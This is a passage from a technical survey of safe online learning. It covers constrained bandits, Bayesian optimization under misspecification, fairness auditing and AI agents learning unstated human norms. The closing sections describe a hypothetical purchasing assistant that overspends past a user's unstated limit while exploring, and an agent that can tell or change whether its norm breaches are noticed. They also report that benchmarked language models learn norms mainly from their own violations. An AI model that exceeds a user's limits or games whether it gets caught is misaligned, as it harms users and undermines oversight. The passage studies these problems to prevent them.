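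Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) address the noise in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*. They draw many samples from a noise model and use the largest as a bound. Their method stayed safe in a test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the action, while the standard method did not. However, they gave the standard method a noise scale of 0.00001 when the true scale was as high as 0.2, so the test mainly shows what happens when the assumed noise scale is far too small. The new bound may also fail with probability 0.1 in each round, and the proof does not combine these probabilities into a guarantee for the whole run.

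The newest method needs no norm bound. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) samples whole functions from a model chosen by the user, adjusts them to fit the data, and treats an action as safe if all the sampled functions permit it. The method also works for functions with jumps. It tuned a real pendulum controller for 20 iterations without a violation. But its guarantee applies to each iteration separately, so a failure probability of 0.1 would allow an average of two violations in 20 iterations. The guarantee also requires the true function to come from the same distribution as the samples, and the paper leaves the effect of a wrong model to future work.

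### An audit procedure

Most misspecification is easiest to find before the learner gets close to the limit. An audit of the dosing example could proceed as follows.

The designer should compare the sensor with an independent reference at several doses, since the sensor's own readings cannot reveal a consistent error. The designer should then take repeated readings at the starting dose to check that the dose is safe and to check the noise scale. If the noise is normal, 100 readings determine its standard deviation to within about 14%. They provide little evidence about errors that occur once in 10,000 readings, so the designer needs another reason to rule those out.

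A designer can justify the margins by recording where each bound comes from and how much slack would remain if it were twice as large. Enlarging the margins protects against errors up to the size the designer allowed for, but not against larger ones. Where possible, the extra margin should come from a bound such as ε, M or L. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) instead offers the option of multiplying the model's standard deviation by a calibration factor. This helps when the model is overconfident by a similar factor everywhere, but calibration on safe data cannot establish that the factor is large enough beyond that data. The method's controller can also violate its safety condition at a penalty, so the larger margin does not give a strict guarantee.

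The learner can test the model's predictions by increasing the dose in small steps and keeping some readings at each new dose out of the fit. The table shows how many held-out readings it takes for the expected prediction error to reach three standard errors, for a linear model fitted to 11,300 readings at a dose of 0.25.

| Dose | Predicted toxicity | True toxicity | Held-out readings |
|---|---|---|---|
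| 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.133 | 1,475 |
| 0.35 | 0.394 | 0.411 | 294 |
| 0.40 | 0.450 | 0.480 | 100 |
| 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.543 | 48 |

An alarm set at three standard errors would go off only about half the time with these numbers. Taking 2.8 times as many readings would raise this to about 98%. Checks near the limit need fewer readings, but the last dose in the table is already unsafe. The checks at 0.35 and 0.40 would reveal the curve in time. Passing them would show that the model is accurate at the tested doses, to within the error of the test, but would not rule out a sudden jump just above the highest tested dose.

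The learner should have a stopping rule before the run starts. If the average prediction error exceeds its threshold, the learner should return to a starting dose whose safety does not depend on the failed model. A single reading above the limit is a poor trigger because noise alone causes many such readings near the limit. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E in LoSBO to avoid these false alarms, although this gives up some usable range. A stopping rule can limit how long violations last but cannot prevent the first one, though small steps limit its size. For example, going from 0.40 to 0.42 would exceed the limit by only 0.008, assuming toxicity does not jump there.

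The designer should simulate complete runs on difficult systems. If 299 independent runs contain no violation, the designer can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs would contain one. This result applies only to the simulated system, so the designer should repeat the test for each plausible type of curvature, noise and sensor error, and look at the worst result instead of the average.

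## What zero violation costs compared with a small total violation

To guarantee feasibility in every round, a designer must supply a safe starting action with some slack and a model that predicts which untried actions are safe. Algorithms that only keep the total violation small need less information and can make faster progress early on. The better choice depends mostly on how much harm a single violation does.

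### Two ways to add up violations

Net violation lets safe rounds offset unsafe ones, while positive-part violation (called hard violation in the first section) counts only the amounts over the limit. The table shows both measures for four learners in the small example, where toxicity equals the dose and the limit is 0.5.

| Doses over ten rounds | Net violation | Positive-part violation | Unsafe rounds | Worst excess |
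|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 0.25, five of 0.75 | 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Ten of 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| One of 1.0, nine of 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ten of 0.45 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | None |

The third learner has a lower net violation than the second, although it once reached twice the permitted toxicity. Positive-part violation counts only the excesses, so rounds under the limit can't offset them, but it treats ten excesses of 0.05 the same as one of 0.5.

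Regret has a similar weakness, because an unsafe action can earn more than the best feasible one and so make up for losses in other rounds. Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024), in *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, therefore sum only the positive parts of both quantities. (They call the second sum "net safety violation", although safe rounds cannot offset unsafe ones in it.)

### Playing the optimistic choice without scaling it back

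In Sridharan and Yoo's general algorithm, a learning oracle proposes an action from the optimistic set, and a map turns the proposal into a safe action. Sridharan and Yoo also analyse a learner that skips the map and plays the proposed action directly. Its regret is just the oracle's regret.

The confidence widths also bound the violation. Some constraint in the confidence set permits the proposed action, so the true constraint value exceeds the limit by at most the confidence width at that action. The total violation is therefore at most the sum of the widths, about d√T for linear constraints. Their lemma concerns net violation, but this argument also covers positive-part violation because widths are never negative.

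With linear losses and one linear constraint, the unscaled learner has regret of order √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the scaled learner's regret bound is (d/b)√T, where d is the dimension and b is the starting slack. With d = 10 and b = 0.5, that is 20 times as large.

The difference is greatest when the learner has no slack. In the unit-disc trap described earlier, where the constraint is a·x ≤ 0 and the loss is the first coordinate, a safe learner stays at 0, while an optimistic one moves towards (−1, 0). If a = (1, 0), this is the best feasible action, and the optimistic learner's regret is of order √T while the safe learner's is T. If a = (−1, 0), the safe learner is already at an optimal action, and the optimistic learner's move violates the constraint, so it has to detect the violation from its readings.

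In the small example, both kinds of learner follow the earlier rule x_t = 0.5/(â_t + k·σ_t), where a positive k adds a safety margin and a negative k makes the choice optimistic. The expected values below are rough and cover a million rounds with normal noise.

| k | Positive-part regret | Positive-part violation | Net violation | Unsafe rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1,100 | Almost 0 | −1,100 | Almost none |
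| 3 | 600 | 0.1 | −600 | 0.13% |
| 1 | 217 | 17 | −200 | 16% |
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 50% |
| −3 | 0.1 | 600 | 600 | 99.87% |

A designer who cared only about the two positive-part sums and weighted them equally would choose k = 0. With k = 0, the learner breaks the limit in half of its rounds, usually by very little. This works here because there is only one unknown coefficient and every reading gives information about it. With more dimensions, a learner that follows its estimates may stop measuring a direction that matters, as in the two-drug example.

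### Linear bandits without a known safe action

DOSS (Doubly-Optimistic Safe Selection) applies the same idea when rewards are unknown. In each round it plays the action with the highest upper confidence bound in the optimistic set. ROFUL proposes an action in the same way and then shortens it. Gangrade and colleagues show that the positive-part regret and the violation in a round are each at most the confidence width at the played action, so each adds up to about d√T over T rounds.

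DOSS requires only that a feasible action exists. This helps when the obvious safe action has no slack. In one example, a second drug controls the side effects of a first, and the constraint is a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0. Giving neither drug is safe but lies exactly at the limit, so a per-round method cannot start from there.

Choosing DOSS's action is NP-hard in general. A simplified version solves (2d)^{U+1} convex programs per round, where U is the number of unknown constraints. For d = 5, that is 100 programs when there is one unknown constraint and 100,000 when there are four.

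Gangrade and Saligrama avoid most of this computation with two relatives of S-COLTS, their per-round algorithm. Both randomly perturb the reward and constraint estimates and play the best action for the perturbed problem, without scaling it back:

- **E-COLTS** assumes that some action has positive slack, but the learner need not know which. By round t, it has spent on the order of √t rounds (for a fixed dimension) on a fixed list of exploratory actions. These rounds ensure that the perturbed problem eventually has a feasible solution.
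- **R-COLTS** assumes only that a feasible action exists. It draws on the order of log t perturbations per round and uses the one with the highest apparent reward. Each draw has at least a fixed chance of permitting the best feasible action and not undervaluing it. If that chance were 25%, all of 50 draws would fail only about once in 1.8 million rounds.

The table compares these algorithms with the per-round ones. OPT-PESS is Gangrade and Saligrama's label for the optimistic-pessimistic methods, such as LC-LUCB. As before, s is the slack of an action and g is its reward gap.

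| Method | What must exist or be known | Regret, up to logarithms | Positive-part violation | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-PESS | Known safe action with slack | (1 + g/s)·d√T | 0 | NP-hard in general |
| S-COLTS | Known safe action with slack | (1 + g/s)·d^{3/2}√T | 0 | One program with linear constraints |
| DOSS | A feasible action exists | d√T | d√T | NP-hard in general |
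| E-COLTS | An action with slack exists | (1 + g/s)·d^{3/2}√T + d³/s⁴, for the best choice of action | d^{3/2}√T | One program with linear constraints |
| R-COLTS | A feasible action exists | d^{3/2}√T | d^{3/2}√T | About log t such programs |

The zero-violation guarantees hold with high probability. If the known safe action has a slack of 0.05 and a reward gap of 0.5, S-COLTS's bound contains a factor of 11 that R-COLTS's bound does not. E-COLTS falls in between. If another action has a slack and gap of 0.5 each, E-COLTS's factor is 2, even though the learner isn't told about that action. However, E-COLTS's bound also has an extra term that can be large because it includes 1/s⁴, where s is the slack. This is 16 for a slack of 0.5 but 10,000 for a slack of 0.1.

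Gangrade and colleagues also compared DOSS with Safe-LTS in a two-dimensional simulation of 10,000 rounds. They gave Safe-LTS a starting action with a slack of 0.5. Safe-LTS caused no violations, but it lost over 7,000 of a possible 20,000 units of reward and stayed about 0.3 below the limit on average. DOSS had almost no regret, and its total violation was a little over a quarter of Safe-LTS's regret. It therefore exceeded the limit of 0.5 by an average of between 0.1 and 0.2 per round. In a run this short, a bound of order √T on total violation does little to ensure that the average violation is small.

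### Why regret or violation must reach √T

No algorithm can keep both sums much smaller than √T on every problem. Gangrade and colleagues prove this with the two one-dimensional problems from the section on geometry. In both, the reward is x and the constraint is a·x ≤ 1/4, but a is (1 + κ)/2 in one and (1 − κ)/2 in the other. The constraint readings have independent normal noise with variance 1.

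The proof uses the threshold x = 1/(2(1 − κ²)), which lies between the two optimal actions. If a is the larger value, any action at or above the threshold exceeds the limit by at least κ/4. If a is the smaller value, any action below the threshold loses at least κ/2 in reward. Every learner plays on one side of the threshold in at least half its rounds.

With κ = 1/√T, the readings from a whole run are too noisy to distinguish the two problems reliably, so the learner is often on the wrong side in at least one of them. For T above 16, the proof shows that either expected positive-part regret or expected positive-part violation is at least √T/64 on one of the two problems.

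The only difficulty in these problems is finding the exact position of the best corner, because every other corner either loses at least 1/8 of reward or exceeds the limit by at least 1/8.

The result shows only that each algorithm has some problem that is hard for it. For example, an algorithm that always plays x = 0.5 has no regret or violation when a = 0.5. Gangrade and Saligrama's later summary, that the bound applies "no matter the instance", is therefore too strong. The bound also does not hold when the learner chooses from a finite list of actions, because the learner does not have to locate a corner precisely. In that case, DOSS keeps both sums to order log² T.

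For a per-round learner, the same proof gives a lower bound on regret alone. If the learner's failure probability is 5%, then when a is the larger value, it has at most a 5% chance of spending half the run above the threshold. It must therefore usually stay below the threshold when a is the smaller value, and its expected positive-part regret in that case is at least 0.063√T, or about 63 over a million rounds.

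### What zero violation adds for linear constraints

With linear constraints and positive starting slack, zero violation need not worsen the exponent of T in the general regret bounds. OSOCO, ROFUL and S-COLTS all achieve regret of about √T, as do the algorithms that allow violations. The first per-round algorithms had T^{2/3} bounds, but zero violation does not require that higher rate.

Polytope constraints are an exception. DOSS's positive-part regret is then of order d² log² T/Γ, where Γ measures how clearly the constraints that bind at the optimum differ from other combinations. Once DOSS has identified the binding constraints, it plays slightly beyond the true corner and earns at least as much as the best feasible action. The proof requires the binding constraints to be linearly independent. A per-round learner cannot match this regret on every such problem, because of the 0.063√T bound.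 However, DOSS's total violation still grows as √T.

Guaranteeing zero violation with sublinear regret requires a known safe start with slack, because without slack the regret can be linear in T. Whether slack must also multiply √T is still open. The factor of 11 in the comparison above might be necessary or might come from current algorithms and proofs. The bounds for algorithms that are easy to compute are also a factor of √d worse than the best bounds.

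Dependence on a correct model is harder to express as a rate. DOSS, E-COLTS and R-COLTS use the same linear model and noise assumptions as the per-round methods, so they are also vulnerable to misspecification, but the consequences differ. In the curved toxicity example, the learner that explored first and then kept updating failed completely at per-round feasibility, but its total excess was small. Some methods for total violation, such as Aggarwal's LEDGER, can also work under weaker noise assumptions, because they correct violations after seeing them, while a per-round learner has to predict them.

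### Constraints that an adversary chooses

If the constraints can change arbitrarily, even a small total violation may be impossible to achieve, as Mannor and colleagues showed in 2009. Their benchmark is an action that satisfies the constraint on average over the whole run.

In a simple example, the learner chooses x between 0 and 1 in each of T rounds, and the constraint value should be at most 0. In the first half of the rounds, both the reward and the constraint value are x. In the second half, the reward is 0, and the constraint value is either −x in every round or 0 in every round. If it is −x, choosing x = 1 satisfies the constraint on average and earns T/2, but if it is 0, only x = 0 satisfies the constraint on average.

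Let X be the sum of the learner's actions in the first half, when it cannot know which case will follow. Its regret is T/2 − X in the first case, and its net violation is X in the second, so at least one of these is T/4 or more. The difficulty comes from the benchmark, which may break the constraint for half the run and make up for it later. If the benchmark had to be feasible in every round, the learner could play 0 and have no regret.

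One response is to accept a lower reward. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* describes earlier algorithms that compete with a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward, where ρ is the slack that some strategy has in every round. If ρ is 0.25, the fraction is 20%. These algorithms also bound only the net violation.

The 2026 paper gives bounds that worsen gradually with K, the total distance, over all rounds, between the average constraint values and one fixed constraint. If the learner sees the losses and constraint values of all arms after each round, its regret and positive-part violation are both of order √T + K, even if it does not know K. If an adversary shifts one arm's constraint value by 1 during 1,000 of a million rounds, K is at most 1,000, so both bounds remain of order √T. A shift of 0.1 in half the rounds could make K as large as 50,000, or 0.05 per round.

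The guarantee is weaker for the explore-first version described earlier, in which the learner sees feedback only from the arm it played. With about √T exploratory rounds and K = 1,000, its regret bound is over a million, which is too large to guarantee anything.

As with OPLB, these bounds average the violation over the learner's random choice of arm, so the learner may still play unsafe arms often. The paper notes that if violation were measured on the arms actually played, total violation could grow linearly with the number of rounds even for the optimal strategy.

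### When a small total is enough

A bound on total violation barely limits the violation in any single round. In the small example, a round at twice the limit adds 0.5 to the total. A total positive-part violation of 1,000 over a million rounds would therefore allow 2,000 such rounds, and a total of 0.5 would still allow one.

*Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (Zhang and Mo, 2026) studies sensors that share a wireless channel, where one late reading can trip a circuit breaker. In simulations, a drift-plus-penalty method missed a deadline in 1.65% of time slots, while a method that projected every action onto the current safe set missed none in ten runs. The controller observes the constraint before it acts, so the comparison shows how zero violation differs from a small total violation, but not how much performance is lost when the limit is unknown and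 must be learned.

A limit on total violation is more suitable than requiring zero violation when harm grows smoothly with the amount by which the constraint is exceeded. Chen and colleagues argue that this is often the case in engineering, where components have wide safety factors, and in drug trials where a slightly larger drop in an organ-function score has nearly the same effect on health. They add that a limit on the average response already allows some individual patients to exceed it.

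How good DOSS looks also depends on how harm grows with the excess. If harm is proportional to the square of the excess, DOSS's total harm is only of order d² log² T. If every unsafe round is equally harmful regardless of the excess, the optimistic learner in the small example is about as bad as possible, because it breaks the limit in almost every round.

Some designers can ignore excesses below a tolerance ε. For any such ε, DOSS's remaining violation is of order d² log² T/ε, and the algorithm does not need ε as an input. In the small example with k = −3, the typical excess falls below 0.01 after about 900 rounds, by which point the excesses total about 18. However, the largest excesses come first. Before it has any data, an optimistic learner may give a dose of 1, which has twice the permitted toxicity.

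A designer without a safe starting action can also confine violations to an initial search. *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade et al., 2025) gives an algorithm, FAST, that either finds an action with slack or detects that no feasible action exists. If M is the largest slack available, FAST finds an action with at least half of it in about d³/M² rounds, with a total violation of order d³/M. A per-round method can then start from that action, and the combined procedure has regret of order d^{3/2}√T/M and a total violation that does not grow with T. Because all the planned violations occur during the search, the designer can run it in a simulator or under close supervision.

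## AI agents learning unknown norms

The constraints discussed so far have mostly been physical, such as a line rating or a toxic dose. People also set limits, often without stating them. A few researchers have proposed that an AI agent treat such a norm as an unknown constraint that it must respect while still learning what the norm is.

*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) makes this proposal for bandits. Its agent watches a teacher to learn constraints that come from regulations, values or ethical principles, and uses them to guide its search for reward. The paper's theorem bounds expected regret, but the evidence that the agent follows the constraints is experimental. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018) describes a similar design with a parameter that can be adjusted from following only the learned constraints to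 following only the rewards. At any setting between these extremes, a large enough reward may outweigh a norm.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that agents should not trade some norms off against reward. Its premise, which it labels as normative, is that no gain justifies breaking them, whether or not anyone would notice. Penalties still allow that trade. If an agent gains 6 from each breach and loses 10 when someone notices, which happens half the time, it comes out ahead by 1 on average. Per-round feasibility is closer to the paper's position because no reward makes up for a breach.

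### An unknown fairness metric

Sridharan and Yoo give fairness as an example of an unknown per-round constraint, and cite Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*. In that paper, a learner sees k people in each round, such as loan applicants, and selects person i with probability π_i. Similar people must have similar chances:

|π_i − π_j| ≤ dist(x_i, x_j)

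Here x_i describes person i, and dist measures how much two people differ for the purpose of the decision. The learner does not know dist. After each round, an auditor names every pair that the learner treated too differently, but does not say by how much.

Suppose two applicants would bring rewards of 1 and 0, and the distance between them is 0.5. The best fair choice gives them chances of 0.75 and 0.25, for an expected reward of 0.75. Equal chances are fair whatever the distance, so they are a natural cautious default, with an expected reward of 0.5. But a learner that may never be unfair must always choose equal chances, because the distance might be zero and the auditor's lack of objection to equal chances doesn't rule that out. The learner therefore loses 0.25 in expected reward every round compared with the best fair choice.

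Gillen and colleagues therefore allow some violations. Their algorithm guesses each distance and chooses the best probabilities those guesses allow. If the auditor names a pair, the guess for that pair was too large. If two applicants' probabilities differ by the full guessed distance and the auditor does not object, the guess was not too large. With the same two applicants in every round, repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1 would locate the distance to within 0.001 in ten guesses. To extend this to new applicants, they assume that dist(x, x′) = ‖A(x − x′)‖ for some unknown matrix A. The squared distance is then linear in d² unknown numbers, where d is the number of features.

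The algorithm is unfair by more than ε in at most about k²d² log(d/ε) rounds, with certainty. When ε is of order 1/(k³T), its regret is of order d√T plus a term that grows with log T. This is much better than a √T bound on violations, but it does not guarantee feasibility in every round. An adversary chooses the applicants, so the paper does not try to rule out very small violations.

Later work needs no formula for the distance. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) achieves sublinear regret and a sublinear number of violations even though the auditor reports only a single violation. Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, gives a computationally efficient algorithm with regret of order √T and violations in about T^{3/4} rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 unfair rounds in a million. He explains that avoiding all violations would require auditors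 to state distances, which his method does not ask them to do. They also judge only the policy the learner used. If they object to chances of 0.8 and 0.4, the learner does not know whether they would have accepted 0.6 and 0.4.

### An assistant with an unstated spending limit

For example, an AI assistant might make purchases for a user who is happy with anything up to $80 but has never said so. The assistant knows only that the limit is between $20 and $200. Spending at most $20 is its safe starting action, and the user's disapproval is its constraint feedback.

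If the user objects only to purchases above $80, an assistant that never exceeds the limit hears no objections and stays at $20 permanently, because its safe set cannot expand. An assistant that instead halves the range with each purchase, spending $110, then $65, then $87.50 and so on, finds the limit to within $1 after eight purchases. Four of the eight exceed the limit, the first by $30.

Graded reactions would let the assistant safely make larger purchases. Suppose the user's annoyance is proportional to the purchase amount and reaches 1 at the limit, and the assistant observes it with noise of standard deviation 0.1. If the assistant keeps a margin of three standard errors and its estimate is accurate, it could spend up to about $65 after 25 purchases of $20, and about $71 after 100.

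The assistant can also ask before it buys. It buys anything up to the highest amount the user has approved, skips anything above the lowest amount the user has refused, and asks about the rest, so it never exceeds the limit. If the price of each requested item is random and uniform between $0 and $200, the assistant asks an average of about 13 times in the first 1,000 requests and 18 times in the first 10,000, because each answer narrows the range of prices it has to ask about.

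### Asking for help instead of exploring

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a general version of this idea. In each round, an agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm), and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it in every round. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

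In the traps described earlier, the only safe action gave no information. Asking the mentor is as safe as the mentor is and also gives information, so it can replace risky exploration.

Access to a mentor is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions is sublinear, worst-case regret tends to 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the situations into many sections, so that an answer in one gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. In a typical version of the construction, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through the whole run is about 1 in 77,000.

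Their positive result relies on two assumptions. The first, local generalisation, also holds in the impossibility proof. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe there, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The first assumption is that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds little risk. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. The class is learnable if, for example, it has finite VC dimension, which limits the patterns of yes-or-no answers it can produce, and an adversary cannot concentrate the situations too heavily in a small region.

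The agent runs an online learner that predicts the mentor's action, and it occasionally asks the mentor for help at random to train the learner. It also asks whenever the mentor has not recommended the predicted action in any situation within distance ε of the current one. The learner limits the number of mistakes to R, and the distance rule limits the added risk of each mistake to Lε, so the total added risk is at most LεR. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds of this kind for situations with n features. The table gives the values of its formulas for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

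| Features n | Questions, T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} | Added risk over the run, T^{−1/(2n+2)} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |

If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the value in the last column serves as δ. But the designer cannot choose this value freely, and it falls slowly as T grows.

The spending assistant can ask far fewer questions because approval of one amount also covers every smaller amount. Most norms lack this structure. If the user objects to one shop and the assistant rarely sees the same shop twice, it has to ask about every new shop. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalisation, an agent cannot in general avoid all mistakes by asking only a few questions, even if the class has finite VC dimension.

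The 2025 paper also covers actions that permanently change what the agent can do later. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without help. With a mentor, the agent's regret relative to the mentor is of order T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike the method of Stradi and colleagues, this method needs no known safe policy, but it must measure the distance between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

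### Where norms differ from physical limits

| Difference | Linear per-round methods | Unknown fairness metric | Asking a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norm has no numerical margin | Guarantee fails | Fails without an underlying distance | Holds if similar situations carry similar risks |
| People do not report some breaches | Holds if the learner knows which readings are missing | Guarantee fails if a breach brings no report | Unaffected, since only answers count |
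| Context changes the norm | Needs a model that includes the context | Holds if the distance function stays fixed | Holds if x includes the context |
| Refusing also breaks a norm | Needs a different safe starting action | Outside the model | Holds if the mentor answers in time |

A norm without a margin may change abruptly between situations that look alike. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the risk jumps for any spot above 3 mm, the two spots are not similar in the relevant sense, and a distance based on size alone would mislead the agent.

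Missing feedback does not weaken the safety guarantee if the assistant can recognise it. Suppose the user reviews a random quarter of purchases and says which ones. In the linear case, the assistant learns only from those reviews, and its regret roughly doubles. If the user says nothing about the purchases they missed, the assistant may mistake an unnoticed breach for an approved purchase, and its model is then misspecified. With a user who overlooks 70% of breaches, ten breaches in a row would go unnoticed about 3% of the time. The assistant could therefore repeat a purchase ten times and treat continued silence as evidence of approval, but it would risk committing ten breaches. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* raises a harder case, in which an agent can tell, or even change, whether anyone would notice a breach.

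The assistant has to ask more questions when the norm depends on context. If the spending limit differed across 50 unrelated categories, it would ask about 270 times in the first 1,000 requests instead of 13. Sridharan and Yoo also require the initial actions to be safe in every context, which limits the choice of starting action. For example, a $20 purchase may be fine for stationery but unacceptable from a charity's restricted fund. If the assistant can't see the context, the norm appears to change without warning, and a per-round guarantee requires a bound on that change.

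People may also disagree about the norm. Bechavod considers panels in which an extra objection can never cancel a reported violation. He proves that for any pair of people, such a panel always reaches the same verdict as one particular auditor. Similarly, if three family members have spending limits of $60, $80 and $120, a majority objects to any purchase above $80, so the assistant can treat $80 as a single limit. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) lets the designer vary how many auditors must object, without asking the auditors for anything new.

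Refusing to act can break a norm too. Treating everyone the same never violates the similarity rule, but an assistant that spends nothing may leave an electricity bill unpaid. A safe starting action has to avoid both overspending and unpaid bills, for example by paying known bills and spending at most $20 on anything else. Asking the user helps only if they reply before the bill is due. The mentor model assumes that the agent can always get an answer before it acts and that asking never breaks a norm. Plaut and colleagues leave cautious learning without a mentor to future work.

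### Learning from other people's behaviour

An assistant can also learn a norm without breaking it by watching others. If a colleague spends $70 and the user is content, the assistant can infer that $70 is acceptable, provided the same limit applies to both. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) points out that agents can learn little from violations in a community where most comply, and proposes learning from compliant behaviour instead. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents infer explicit rules from what others do. They need orders of magnitude less experience than agents that adjust their habits in response to sanctions. These results are empirical and carry no per-round guarantee.

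Current language models make little use of public sanctions as evidence of unknown norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested them in simulated communities with 50 arbitrary hidden norms, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should have. A model had 200 steps to learn a norm and saw a public sanction whenever anyone broke it. It then had to complete new tasks without a single violation. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when told the norm, so most of its failures came from not learning it.

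The models learned mainly from their own violations, the one source of evidence that a per-round guarantee rules out. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief while other agents made 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and revised the belief only after its own next sanction. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from others' behaviour. Li and colleagues gave the models no way to ask questions, so the benchmark does not test whether asking would have replaced those violations.
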